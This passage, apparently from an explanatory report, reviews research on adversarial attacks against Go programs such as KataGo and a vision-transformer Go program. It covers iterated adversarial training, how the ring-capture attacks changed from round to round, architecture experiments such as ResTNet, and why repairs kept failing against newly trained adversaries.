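In May 2024, KataGo also began releasing stronger, larger networks with 28 blocks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would first have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their modified code. Their results do not show how well the larger networks would hold up against an adversary trained to beat them.

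## Repair by repeated rounds of attack and defence

In Wu's repair, other people had to find each new attack before he could add positions against it. Tseng and colleagues automated this exchange with a method they call iterated adversarial training. They alternately trained a defender and an attacker for nine rounds to see whether the defender could learn to resist new attacks until none were left.

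The procedure starts with the 2022 network as victim v0 and the original cyclic adversary as a0. Round $n$ has two steps:

1. Train the victim $v_n$, starting from $v_{n-1}$. It plays 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levels off.
2. Train the adversary $a_n$, starting from $a_{n-1}$, by victim-play against the new victim. Stop when it wins most games against a victim with a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its share of the compute budget.

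Tseng and colleagues used a far higher share of adversarial games than KataGo's own training did, because they cared more about robustness than Wu did and were willing to lose some ordinary playing strength for it. Their victim also played whole games against the adversary, which is less efficient than starting from seeded positions but doesn't require a Go expert. They trained in repeated rounds, so the victim faced a series of attacks, each trained against its latest defence.

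### Training the victims

The 18 percent share came from preliminary experiments with mixtures of old game data. When self-play supplied 80 percent of the data or less, the network often became much weaker against a copy of the 2022 network. At 95 percent or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. The researchers settled on 90 percent. A self-play game produces about twice as much data as a game against the adversary, where the victim learns only from its own moves, so they needed 82 percent of games to be self-play:

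$$\frac{2 \times 82}{2 \times 82 + 18} \approx 0.90.$$

During this training the victim used 300 visits and the adversary 600. About half of the adversary's visits called the victim's network to predict its replies, and the rest called the adversary's much smaller network, so the two sides used roughly the same amount of compute.

At 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on, but it seldom reached 100 percent. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers trained for another 47 without getting the perfect record they hoped for. Even a few losses in a hundred games are a poor result against an opponent that plays Go this badly. At 4 visits, the victims remained easy to beat throughout the experiment.

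The repairs made v9 slightly weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against v9 when both used 4,096 visits, but v9 is still far above human level.

### Reading the win-rate matrix

Tseng and colleagues played every victim against every adversary and arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each victim and a column for each adversary. They made a separate grid for each level of victim search. In simplified form, the first three rounds look like this when the victim has 16 visits:

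| | a0 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | adversary wins | adversary wins | adversary wins | adversary wins |
| v1 | victim wins | adversary wins | adversary wins | adversary wins |
| v2 | victim wins | victim wins | adversary wins | adversary wins |
| v3 | victim wins | victim wins | victim wins | adversary wins |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows adaptive attacks, pairing each victim with the adversary trained to beat it. Just below the diagonal, each victim faces the adversary it has just trained against, which is now a fixed attack. Entries further down and to the left pair victims with adversaries from earlier rounds. Entries above the diagonal pair adversaries with older victims.

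The victims keep beating old adversaries because they keep training on the old games. Their window of recent training data was large enough to hold every game from earlier defence rounds. The researchers had not planned this, but it works somewhat like the long record of past play in fictitious play. If the victims had forgotten old attacks, the grid would contain adversary wins below the diagonal.

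The adversaries' training runs were longer than the victims' and their data windows smaller, so all data from one round had left the window within the first 132 million training steps of the next round. The adversaries still beat the older victims, which suggests that an attack strong enough for the latest victim also works on its predecessors.

Wins below the diagonal show resistance only to fixed attacks. If the defence were improving, the diagonal would show victims becoming harder to beat for an adversary with a given amount of training. On the diagonal, a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. But a9 beat all the victims, including v5, v6 and v8, even at 4,096 visits, so Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries got stuck refining the first attack that worked to some extent. They allow that those victims might have required more training to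 attack, but consider it equally plausible that the adversaries were unlucky.

### How the rings changed

All nine adversaries captured rings. To compare them, the researchers took games each adversary won, rotated or reflected the boards so that the rings lay in the same area, and mapped the stones' positions at the moment of capture. These maps and a study of individual games show how the attack changed from round to round.

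| Adversary | Most visits used by the victim in its training | Training in that round (GPU-days) | Typical ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1,024 | 238 | Has one eye and surrounds a small living group |
| a2 | 1,024 | 439 | Larger, around a very large group |
| a3 | 256 | 273 | Smaller, less regular and nearer the centre |
| a4 | 256 | 1,195 | Around a small group at the edge of the adversary's territory |
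| a5 | 32 | 862 | Like a4's, but larger |
| a6 | 16 | 304 | Much like a5's |
| a7 | 64 | 491 | Around a group with kos, most often two or three |
| a8 | 16 | 308 | Around a group that usually has one ko |
| a9 | 512 | 1,005 | Slightly smaller, around a diamond of four stones |

Most of the adversaries built the inner group early and let the victim claim the area around it. Adversaries a4 to a6 instead claimed territory of their own first, with the future inner group at its edge, and then let the victim invade. The invasion cut off the inner group and completed the ring.

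The final adversary at first used two kos in a very consistent shape, then switched to the diamond. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's site, describes one of its wins over v9 at 65,536 visits. The adversary completes the diamond in the centre on move 39, and v9 has closed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then lets the ring grow while gradually surrounding it. The encirclement is complete at move 193 and the ring can no longer be saved, although the adversary does not capture it until move 231.

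These attacks look nearly the same to a person. Someone playing v9's side in that game could capture the diamond, which has few liberties and cannot be defended, before the adversary closes in on the ring. The living group inside a1's ring cannot be captured, but the ring already has one eye and would be safe with a second. In either case, the player has to notice that the ring is not yet safe and use a move to secure it. Tseng and colleagues judge that anyone who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all. They did not report a test with amateurs, but their judgement fits the simple defences available in the published games.

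The next adversary could usually win again by changing details such as the size or position of the inner group. Those changes should have made little difference if v1 had learned from a0 to check whether any ring can escape, so the victims learned something narrower than that.

### Attacking v9

Tseng and colleagues then trained three adversaries against v9. The first, a9, continued from a8, and no victim ever trained against a9. The other two attacked v9 without access to v1 through v8, as an outsider would have to if only the finished program were available.

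| Adversary | Starting point | Total training (GPU-days) | v9's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | Early checkpoint of a0 | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | Early checkpoint of a0 | 1,401 | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | a0 | 2,434 | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | a0 | 2,434 | 4,096 | 5% |

The results for a9 are the most damaging. It trained against v9 limited to 512 visits, yet won 42 percent of games when v9 used 128 times as many. It also won 36 percent of games against KataGo's December 2023 network using 4,096 visits. It had never trained against that network, which had a different defence and architecture from v9.

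In the introduction to the final version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues give a9's win rate as 90 percent but do not state the number of visits. It must be well below 4,096, where a9 won 59 percent. It is most likely 256 or 512, because a9 had to win 90 percent of its training games at 256 visits before moving on to 512, the highest level in its curriculum. The 90 percent was therefore achieved on a much easier task than the 42 percent. The introduction to the first version gave the atari adversary's 81 percent instead.

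According to the same introduction, training a9 took 26 percent as much compute as training v9. Both totals include the compute for the original adversary and a1 through a8, since v9 could not have existed without them. An attacker who already had a8 would need only the last 1,005 GPU-days of training, less than 4 percent of v9's total. An attacker who had only v9 could not repeat a9's training with any amount of compute, because each earlier adversary trained against a victim from an earlier round. The atari and stall adversaries are a better guide to how much compute such an attacker would need.

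### The atari and stall adversaries

The atari adversary started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It trained against v9 at settings from 1 visit up to 512. After about 500 GPU-days, it won more than 60 percent of games against v9 at 256 visits. Its total training took less than 5 percent of the compute used to train v9.

Its rings contain bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones that face each other across a gap one point wide. Players normally value the shape because the opponent cannot cut it. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points between the pairs, the owner connects them by playing on the other. The adversary leads v9 to build a long ring held together by several of these joints, and leaves many of its own stones in atari nearby.

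In the annotated game, v9 makes its first bamboo joint on move 24 and has a large ring by move 102. The adversary spends more than a hundred moves surrounding it. From move 217, the adversary threatens to split the joints, and v9 connects on moves 218 and 220, each time using up one of the ring's liberties. Connecting again on move 222 leaves the ring with a single liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on move 223. Instead of connecting, v9 could have captured one of the many stones in atari.

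This resembles the strategy the original adversary used before it turned to rings. Both fail against deep search because the capture comes immediately after the mistake.

The stall adversary started from the fully trained cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. It opens by passing several times, and in one game it places its first stone on move 9. When the adversary plays Black, v9 could answer the first pass by passing too and win by komi, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained under the other setting would have found a different attack.

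The purpose of the passes is unclear. They might produce unfamiliar positions or help the adversary form the long groups it tends to build near the edge. Those groups leave both players useful moves at the side of the board, which may draw v9's search away from its ring. The adversary won about 91 percent of games against v9 while using 64 visits to v9's 512, so it did not win by searching more.

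The researchers had expected the stall adversary to hold up better against deep search than the atari adversary, because the attack it started from already did. Its failure is also harder to explain by a short gap between v9's mistake and the capture, because in the annotated game v9 could still save its ring at move 232 and the adversary did not capture it until move 341.

Neither adversary improved much with further training. This is weak evidence that v9 was safe from them, since the original cyclic adversary had also stalled before it suddenly began to beat victims that used deep search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether a longer run would lead to a similar jump.

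### A failed defence or an unfinished one

The experiment did not produce a program that resists new attacks. After nine rounds of training on rings, v9 was still vulnerable to another ring attack, and it made mistakes an amateur could have avoided. At low search, the defence may not even have increased the amount of training an attacker needed. The atari adversary learned to beat v9 at 256 visits with less training than the original adversary had needed against the unprotected 2022 network. However, the two amounts are not directly comparable, because the newer adversary played more of its training games on the full-size board and used different settings.

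At high search, v9 was clearly harder to attack. The atari adversary won 4 percent of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits, compared with 94 percent for the original adversary, after slightly less training, against the 2022 network with the pass-alive repair. The defence also worked against at least one attack from outside the loop, the continuous adversary, which won only 5 percent of its games against v9. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary for general readers, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) write that attacks on the defended programs took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that v9 gained no robustness to new attacks. In the final version, they say only that it was not robust to them, which fits these results better.

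It is harder to say whether more rounds would have helped. The researchers stopped because they had used up their compute budget. Training the attackers had taken about 18 times as much compute as training the victims. In the fourth round, they used about 420 GPU-days on a training schedule they later considered unnecessary. From the fifth round to the eighth, no adversary got beyond victims with 64 visits. The victims trained with 300 visits, so they were practising against opponents they already beat most of the time. Throughout the ninth round, v9 won about 97 percent of its training games against a8. Its main gain was at 8 visits, where its win rate rose from 49 to 74 percent.

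The later rounds therefore tested the method less severely than one would expect from a total of nine rounds. The victims' results against the continuous adversary improved up to v4 and then levelled off. This kind of training may have reached its limit, but the results also levelled off at the point when the adversaries became too weak to teach the victims much.

A tenth victim trained against a9 would have faced a much stronger opponent, but it would almost certainly have learned to beat a9, as earlier victims had learned to beat their adversaries. To show that the victims were becoming more robust, the researchers would have had to train new adversaries against successive victims, with the same starting point and settings each time, and find that each new adversary needed more compute than the last to reach the same win rate at high search. The schedules, settings and stopping points changed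 too often in the nine rounds for such a comparison.

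## Replacing the network architecture

Adversarial training gave KataGo more practice with rings but kept its convolutional architecture. The other programs known to misjudge rings also use convolutional networks, though this is only probable for FineArt and Golaxy, which are closed-source. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program without convolutions and attacked it in the same way to test whether convolutional networks were the cause of the weakness.

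### How a local rule could fail on a ring

A convolutional layer passes information only between nearby points. Wu hypothesizes that the network therefore learns a local test of whether a group will live, and that this test works on ordinary groups but fails on large rings because information can travel around the ring and return to where it started.

A small ring shows how this could lead to a wrong count. White's stones on the eight points around D4, from C3 to E5, form a closed ring. Black has filled every point bordering the ring on the outside except B4, D6, F4 and D2. Besides the empty point D4, the ring has four liberties, each touching a different stone.

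Suppose the network counts liberties by a simple rule. Each white stone starts with the number of liberties it touches and sends this number to both neighbours. In every later layer, it passes what it has just received from one neighbour to the other. It also adds everything it receives to its own total. The table shows the total at C3, which touches no liberties. For comparison, the middle column shows the total when a black stone on D3 breaks the ring, leaving an open chain of seven stones with three liberties.

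| Layers | Total at C3, open chain | Total at C3, closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct count | 3 | 4 |

On the open chain, each number travels to the end and stops, so the total settles at the right value. On the ring, the numbers keep going round in both directions, so the total is correct after three layers but has doubled after seven and continues to grow.

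A real network would not follow such a simple rule. Training would also probably correct the error on a ring this small, because small rings surround ordinary eyes and occur in almost every game. Large rings whose safety is in doubt are rare, so training has few chances to correct the same error on them. Because KataGo receives the current liberty counts as an input, its error is more likely about something it has to compute, such as whether a group's eyes are real.

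In Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example involving eyes. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more, the eye is usually false, which means the opponent can threaten some of the stones around it and force the owner to fill it in. This rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a group that loops through two eyes that both look false. The stones on either side of one eye also border the other, so the opponent can't capture them separately, and the group lives.

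In this case, the local rule makes a living ring look dead. The cyclic attack depends on the opposite mistake, so the eye rule cannot explain it directly, but the rule does show that a method based on nearby points can be right about nearly every group and still be wrong about a loop. Wu says in the interview that people aren't entirely sure why networks misjudge rings, and he partly attributes it to how rarely rings appear in the training data.

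KataGo's network also uses averages and maxima taken over the whole board, and Wu recalls that it became much stronger once he added them. But they discard most of the information about where things are. The network can use them to estimate roughly who is ahead or detect a ko somewhere on the board, but they are poorly suited to working out whether two particular stones belong to the same ring.

### A Go program built on attention

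A vision transformer is a network first developed for recognising images, and it uses attention instead of convolutions. For each part of the board, an attention layer uses the contents of all the parts to calculate how relevant each one is, then adds up their information, weighted by relevance. Two stones on opposite sides of a ring can therefore influence each other within one layer.

Research on image recognition also gave some reason to expect transformers to help. Several studies reviewed by Tseng and colleagues found vision transformers modestly more robust to adversarial changes than convolutional networks, although others dispute this.

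Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer for 563 GPU-days, about 2.6 percent of the computation they estimate for KataGo's 2022 network. The training procedure was much like KataGo's, and the program learned only from games against itself. Earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people or convolutional programs, so they might have picked up those players' misjudgements.

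The new program was slower to train than a convolutional one and weaker for the same amount of computation per move. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack project's website, the program's estimated rating at 32,768 visits is 3,877, which equals the highest rating any human had reached by May 2024. KataGo's December 2023 network is rated slightly higher with 64 visits. On the KGS server, the new program ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots.

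The researchers also arranged three games against professionals. The results are below, together with those of the attacks.

| Opponent | Program's visits | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| Yilun Yang, 7 dan professional | 65,536 | Won by 12 points |
| Ryan Li, 4 dan professional | 65,536 | Lost by resignation |
| Ryan Li, rematch | 65,536 | Won by 4 points |
| Original cyclic adversary | 512 | Lost 2.5% of games |
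| Adversary with further training against the program | 65,536 | Lost 78% of games |
| Kellin Pelrine, by hand | 65,536 | Lost the published game by resignation |

Three games are too few to measure strength, and Li agreed to avoid the Flying Dagger in the rematch. He had won the first game after starting this complicated opening sequence, which had troubled earlier programs. The transformer made several mistakes in it and was well behind by move 61. In the rematch, the program gave Li a chance to play the sequence at move 11, but he didn't take it. Still, the games, the KGS results and the matches against KataGo all suggest that the program has roughly top professional strength at these settings.

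KataGo had learned to handle the Flying Dagger by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer's training did not include. The transformer therefore shared at least two weaknesses with convolutional programs, even though it had never been trained on their games.

### How the attacks worked

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games without further training. This is close to its 3.5 percent win rate against ELF OpenGo. Both rates are significant because the adversary loses to amateurs. The project's website shows four of the adversary's wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four of its losses, each by more than 260 points.

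Tseng and colleagues then trained this adversary further against the transformer. It won 78 percent of games against the program at 65,536 visits, twice the number at which the program's rating matches the best human's. It still wins by capturing rings, but its stones lie low around the edges while the transformer controls a huge centre. The board becomes very crowded, often with a small group inside the ring.

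In one game, the adversary claims a place in the centre on move 17 and completes its inner group by move 49. The transformer does not close the ring around this group until move 248. On move 255, the transformer captures the inner group, which would normally be a good way to save the ring, but the adversary plays back into the empty space and sets up a new inner group. The ring is lost by move 283, although the adversary does not capture it until move 335. The transformer would have to search very far ahead to see a capture 52 moves away if its network misjudged the positions along the way.

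Pelrine used a simpler plan. By move 56 he had a square group in place, a shape the original adversary had used in some of its wins against this program. He then surrounded the ring with groups that had many liberties, so the transformer would have had to notice the danger early to escape by capturing one of them. From about move 176, he filled in the ring's liberties and forced the transformer to make the last connections that closed the ring. The transformer's position was hopeless after move 208, and it resigned at move 244.

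### What the experiment rules out

A Go program that uses attention instead of convolutions can still have the cyclic weakness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and suggest that the cause is AlphaZero-style self-play training or deep learning more generally.

The original adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it also won some games against the transformer without being changed. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that convolutional programs and the transformer misjudge rings for unrelated reasons. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the difficulty cannot just be that information has to travel a long way across a full-size board.

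Wu could still be right that the network learns a local rule. Attention allows a network to compare distant stones, but the network doesn't have to use this ability to check for rings. If passing information from stone to stone gives the right answer for almost every group in self-play, a transformer could learn to do that too. Convolution would then be only one of several ways to arrive at the local rule.

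The experiment also doesn't show whether attention helps a little. The transformer had much less training than KataGo and played worse at the same number of visits, so its 78 percent loss rate can't be compared directly with KataGo's. A fair comparison would need a convolutional network with the same training as the transformer, and an adversary trained equally long against each network.

Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper vision transformer, or some other design, might solve the problem. Depth could matter because working out which stones are connected may take several steps, and each layer can do only a limited amount of computation.

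### Mixing convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024; presented at IJCAI 2025) came closer to a fair comparison. Its network, ResTNet, alternates between convolutional residual blocks and transformer blocks.

Ju and colleagues first compared different arrangements of six blocks on a 9 by 9 board, giving each network the same amount of self-play training. Against four KataGo networks, with two seconds per move, the purely convolutional version won 54.6 percent of games and the pure transformer won 39.9 percent. The best arrangement, which won 60.8 percent, had two residual blocks followed by a transformer block, then the same three again. Starting with a transformer block worked badly. They think the network needs to recognise local shapes before it can make good use of information from the whole board.

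The experiment on the full-size board compared a ResTNet with ten blocks, three of them transformer blocks, to a convolutional network with ten residual blocks. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, because self-play would have taken more computation. With five seconds per move, ResTNet won 60.9 percent of games against four KataGo networks and the convolutional network won 53.6 percent. All four opponents were small 10-block networks, far weaker than the KataGo networks that the adversaries had attacked.

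Ju and colleagues then tested both on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. They gave the networks an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. If $o_i$ is the true owner of point $i$ and $\hat{o}_i$ is the prediction, the mean squared error over $n$ points is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{o}_i-o_i)^2.$$

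The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4 for a network that is completely confident and wrong about every point. The convolutional network's error was above 3.6 in 11 of the 24 games. If the error were averaged over the whole board, the network would have to be wrong about almost every point to reach this level, so the figures presumably refer to the stones of the ring.

The average error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. This is a large improvement, but a network that predicted 0 everywhere, favoring neither player as the owner of any point, would have an error of exactly 1. ResTNet did worse than that in 11 of the 24 games, and the convolutional network in 20. On average, the convolutional network's predictions about rings were confidently wrong, while ResTNet's were about as accurate as predicting 0, though in several games ResTNet's were almost perfect.

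The other measure is the share of games lost to the adversary. Ju and colleagues took an opening from each of the 24 games, with the ring already on the board, and had each network play 30 games from it against the original adversary. To win, the network had to recognize the danger and find the right sequence of moves. The convolutional network lost 70.44 percent of its 720 games and ResTNet lost 23.91 percent. ResTNet did better from all 24 openings, but its results varied widely. It lost none of the 30 games from one opening and half from another.

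Judging a ring at the end of a game is also easier than saving it in time. In three of the games, the convolutional network's error was below 0.01, yet it lost 67 to 93 percent of the games it played from the corresponding openings. This comparison assumes that Ju and colleagues list the games and openings in the same order.

The improvement seems to extend to other patterns that stretch across the board. In a ladder, one player keeps putting a group in atari while the other keeps extending it, and the chase runs diagonally until the group reaches friendly stones or the edge. Ju and colleagues froze both trained networks, added a small output to each, and trained it to predict whether the group would escape. The predictions were right 80 percent of the time with ResTNet and 59 percent with the convolutional network. Since only the new outputs could learn, the difference must come from information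 the networks already represented.

The two full-size networks learned from the same games for the same number of training steps, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that attention helps with rings. It also shows that a convolutional network can misjudge rings without having trained by self-play, which counts against explanations that rely on self-play alone.

But Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet only against a fixed attack, not an adversary trained against it, and they mention other adversarial strategies only as a subject for future research. The vision transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games to the same adversary, then 78 percent once that adversary had trained against it. ResTNet's 23.91 percent isn't comparable with the 2.5 percent, because ResTNet's games started with a ring already in place. A new adversary might find rings that ResTNet judges badly, and the openings from which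 ResTNet still loses almost half its games would be an obvious place to start.

### KataGo's own transformers

In both studies, pure transformers played worse than convolutional networks with the same amount of computation. KataGo's developers have since found designs that play better. On 29 July 2026, they released version 1.17.0, the first official version that supports transformer networks. KataGo's training site describes these as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. Shin's match had ended eight days before the release, so he probably faced a convolutional network.

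Version 1.18 made the transformers run faster and corrected some rules used in generating training games. On 25 August, the developers added the first transformers to KataGo's public training run and announced that self-play would soon switch to them. By mid-September, they reported that training was going well, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems they were trying to fix.

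The announcements don't quantify the gain in strength. On the training site, the highest-rated network with a reliable Elo rating is now a transformer, but the rating games give both networks the same number of visits, which favours large, slow networks over small, fast ones. According to the site, each doubling of a network's speed on given hardware may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points, so a lead at equal visits can shrink or disappear at equal time. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports much better analysis at almost the same speed after switching to the strongest transformer, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This supports the developers' claim, but the company is describing its own product and gives no measurements.

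None of this shows how well the transformers handle rings. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and a network that misjudges large rings loses few rating points if its opponents never try to build them. Neither the training site's announcements nor AI Sensei mentions a test on cyclic positions, and no attack on the new networks appears to have been published. Fewer mistakes in complicated fights could include fewer mistakes with rings, but the original KataGo was also excellent at complicated fights and still misjudged rings.

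The new networks may well judge rings better than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked, because their training run has included ring positions since December 2022. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He attributes this to the added positions but still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of liberties, eyes and kos to cover them all with examples.

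A good result on the known positions would not show that attention had fixed anything. The transformers have a different architecture from the networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked, but they also had a different amount of training on rings and first learned from games played by convolutional networks. To measure what the architecture contributes, someone would have to train a convolutional network on the same games and then train a new adversary against each network.

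## What the attacks and repairs have in common

Every repair withstood an earlier attack, but every repaired program then lost many games to an adversary trained against it.

| Repair | Fixed attack it stopped or weakened | Adaptive attack that beat it | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-alive rule | Pass | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% | 10% |
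| Seeded training, May 2023 | Original cyclic | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Seeded training, December 2023 | Original cyclic | Continuous | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| Seeded training, December 2023 | Original cyclic | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded training, May 2024 | Continuous, gift | Big | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds (v9) | Original cyclic, a1 to a8 | a9 | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
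| Nine rounds (v9) | Original cyclic, a1 to a8 | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds (v9) | Original cyclic, a1 to a8 | Stall | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic (2.5% at 512 visits) | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares come from Tseng and colleagues and include the training of every network that an adversary started from. The last share is so large because the transformer had little training. Retraining the adversary against it took 409 GPU-days, or 73 percent of the 563 used to train the transformer. It is doubtful that the new architecture weakened the original attack at all, since the original adversary won only 3.5 percent of games against ELF OpenGo, a convolutional program it had not trained against either.

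### Why the win rates cannot be ranked

At 4,096 visits, a9 won 59 percent of its games against v9, and the stall adversary won 5 percent. Sorting this table by win rate would still put the stall adversary near the top and a9 near the bottom. The stall adversary's 91 percent comes from games at 512 visits, where v9 is much easier to beat.

Attacks weaken at different rates as KataGo searches more, so no fixed adjustment can convert a win rate at one number of visits into a win rate at another. The gift and continuous adversaries both won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The continuous adversary still won 65 percent at 4,096 visits, but the gift adversary's win rate fell sharply above 1,024.

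Different networks can also differ in strength at the same number of visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate the transformer's rating at 3,974 with 65,536 visits, while the May 2024 network reaches 3,967 with only 64. The 78 percent and the 56 percent in the table are therefore for victims of very different strength, although both used 65,536 visits. The compute shares are also hard to compare, because the big adversary's 9 percent is 3,671 GPU-days and the 467 percent is only 2,632.

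A fair comparison of attacks keeps the victim and its visits the same. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35 percent of games and the continuous adversary 27 percent, even though the big adversary had trained against a later network and its last training run had used about a quarter as much compute. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had happened to learn a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. A low win rate can therefore result from bad luck in the attacker's training, which makes it weaker evidence of a good defence than it seems.

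### Too many kinds of ring, or too similar an opponent

The programs trained on rings learned to handle the kinds they had met, and new adversaries then found other kinds. Wu explains this by the variety of fights around rings. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none, and an eye of four or more points behaves differently in a fight from a smaller one. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's stones may connect solidly or loosely, and the ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. There may be a ko. These features alone give

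$$3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 108$$

combinations. If the ring, the group inside it and the group around it can each have between two and nine liberties, there are $108 \times 8^3 = 55{,}296$, before counting the ring's size and shape. This is only a rough illustration, since many combinations call for the same move and some may be impossible. But Wu's main run in 2019 had 4.2 million games, and at his estimate of fewer than one large, doubtful ring per thousand games, it would have contained fewer than 4,200 of them. KataGo has trained for much longer since then, but the examples would still be spread thinly.

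Ordinary capturing races vary as much as rings do, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. Wu points out that many of these races are hard even for professionals who have studied them all their lives. KataGo handles them well because self-play produces plenty of them and the network can apply what it learns from one to the next. The network has few examples of rings, and little of what it learns from other fights seems to carry over to them. A person who knows how to count liberties and eyes can use the same method on a ring.

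Tseng and colleagues put more weight on self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. If both copies rate a doomed ring as safe, neither attacks or defends it, so the ring survives and the result reinforces the wrong judgement.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a doomed ring appears in one game in a thousand and that the opponent captures it in one of every twenty such games. Then only one game in 20,000 corrects the network, and for each correction there are nineteen games in which the ring survives. Wu's explanation is mainly about how rarely the rings appear, and that of Tseng and colleagues is mainly about how rarely opponents capture them. Both could be true, in which case each problem would make the other worse.

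Some of the existing evidence favours Wu. Seeded training showed KataGo more rings while it still played against itself, and it became much better at the kinds of ring it practised. Two copies of the same network could evidently find enough of the captures once the ring was on the board, although starting from seeded positions reduced how much they had to explore. In the nine-round experiment, the victim played an adversary instead of itself in 18 percent of its games, and it didn't develop general skill with rings either. This doesn't refute the other explanation, because each adversary kept to much the same kind of ring. The network that Ju and colleagues trained on human games is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on self-play alone.

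The transformer's training history fits both explanations. Tseng and colleagues began with a small transformer and twice replaced it with a larger one, which started from random weights and first learned from the smaller network's old games. Each new network was less vulnerable to the cyclic adversaries at first. The weakness soon returned, before the new network had played any games against itself, so the old games were enough to pass it on. The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in a similar way for comparison. In both networks, vulnerability to the original adversary rose as playing strength increased. Part of that rise may have come from the networks no longer making the needless defensive moves that sometimes save a weak player's ring by accident.

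The attacks failed on the smallest boards, perhaps because self-play covers a larger part of a smaller game. At 512 visits, the gift adversary and a9 started winning with their characteristic attacks on 11 by 11 boards, and the atari adversary only on 15 by 15. Lack of room can't easily explain why the gift attack failed on smaller boards, because a gift needs only a few points, while a large ring needs more space. However, the adversaries played more than half of their training games on the full-size board, so they may not have learned to attack on small ones.

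Separating the two explanations would take new measurements. Researchers could count how often doomed rings arise in ordinary self-play and how often the opponent misses the capture. They could also train copies of one network for the same number of games. Some copies would start from a wide range of computer-generated rings and play an identical opponent, while others would play varied opponents with the usual number of rings. Researchers would then attack each copy with a new adversary, using the same compute each time. Better protection from the wide range of rings would support Wu's explanation, and better protection from the varied opponents would support the explanation from Tseng and colleagues. To measure generalisation directly, researchers could, for example, leave all rings with large eyes out of the training and test only on those.

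### Three weaknesses that differ in kind

The pass attack, the gift attack and the cyclic attack all exploit misjudgements by the network, but some of these weaknesses are harder to fix than others. A rule permanently fixed the pass weakness. A rule would work badly against the cyclic attack, because making KataGo secure every ring immediately would waste moves whenever the ring was in no danger.

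Search mostly fixes the gift weakness, because the damage soon becomes visible. It helps less against the cyclic attack, because an attacker can counter deeper search by hiding the danger further ahead. Training has reduced the cyclic weakness, but the big adversary's results show that it remains.

The same difference affects what a person can copy. Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and then played without a computer's help.

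| Attack | Program | Visits | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | December 2023 network | 1 (no search) | Won, but failed at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | December 2023 network | 512 | Won after more than 20 attempts |
| Big | December 2023 network | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |
| Cyclic | Vision transformer | 65,536 | Won, the easiest of the four |

In the gift attack without search, it was simple to make KataGo offer stones but hard to keep its lead small enough for the gifts to change the result. For the big adversary's attack, Pelrine needed a large inner group, but one that was too large could be invaded or let the ring join KataGo's other stones. He won with the continuous attack by making a double threat that the adversary does not seem to use. He may have missed some part of its strategy, or the adversary may rely on small errors that are hard to find without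 access to the network's output.

Tseng and colleagues think a person could also beat the December 2023 network at higher visits with the continuous attack, if the last move against the ring also made a second threat that would decide the game. They report no wins by hand with the attacks of a9 or the atari and stall adversaries. Pelrine did copy four attacks, which shows that a later attack can still be simple enough for a person to learn. Anyone who learns one from published games does not have to search for it.

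### What it costs to find an attack

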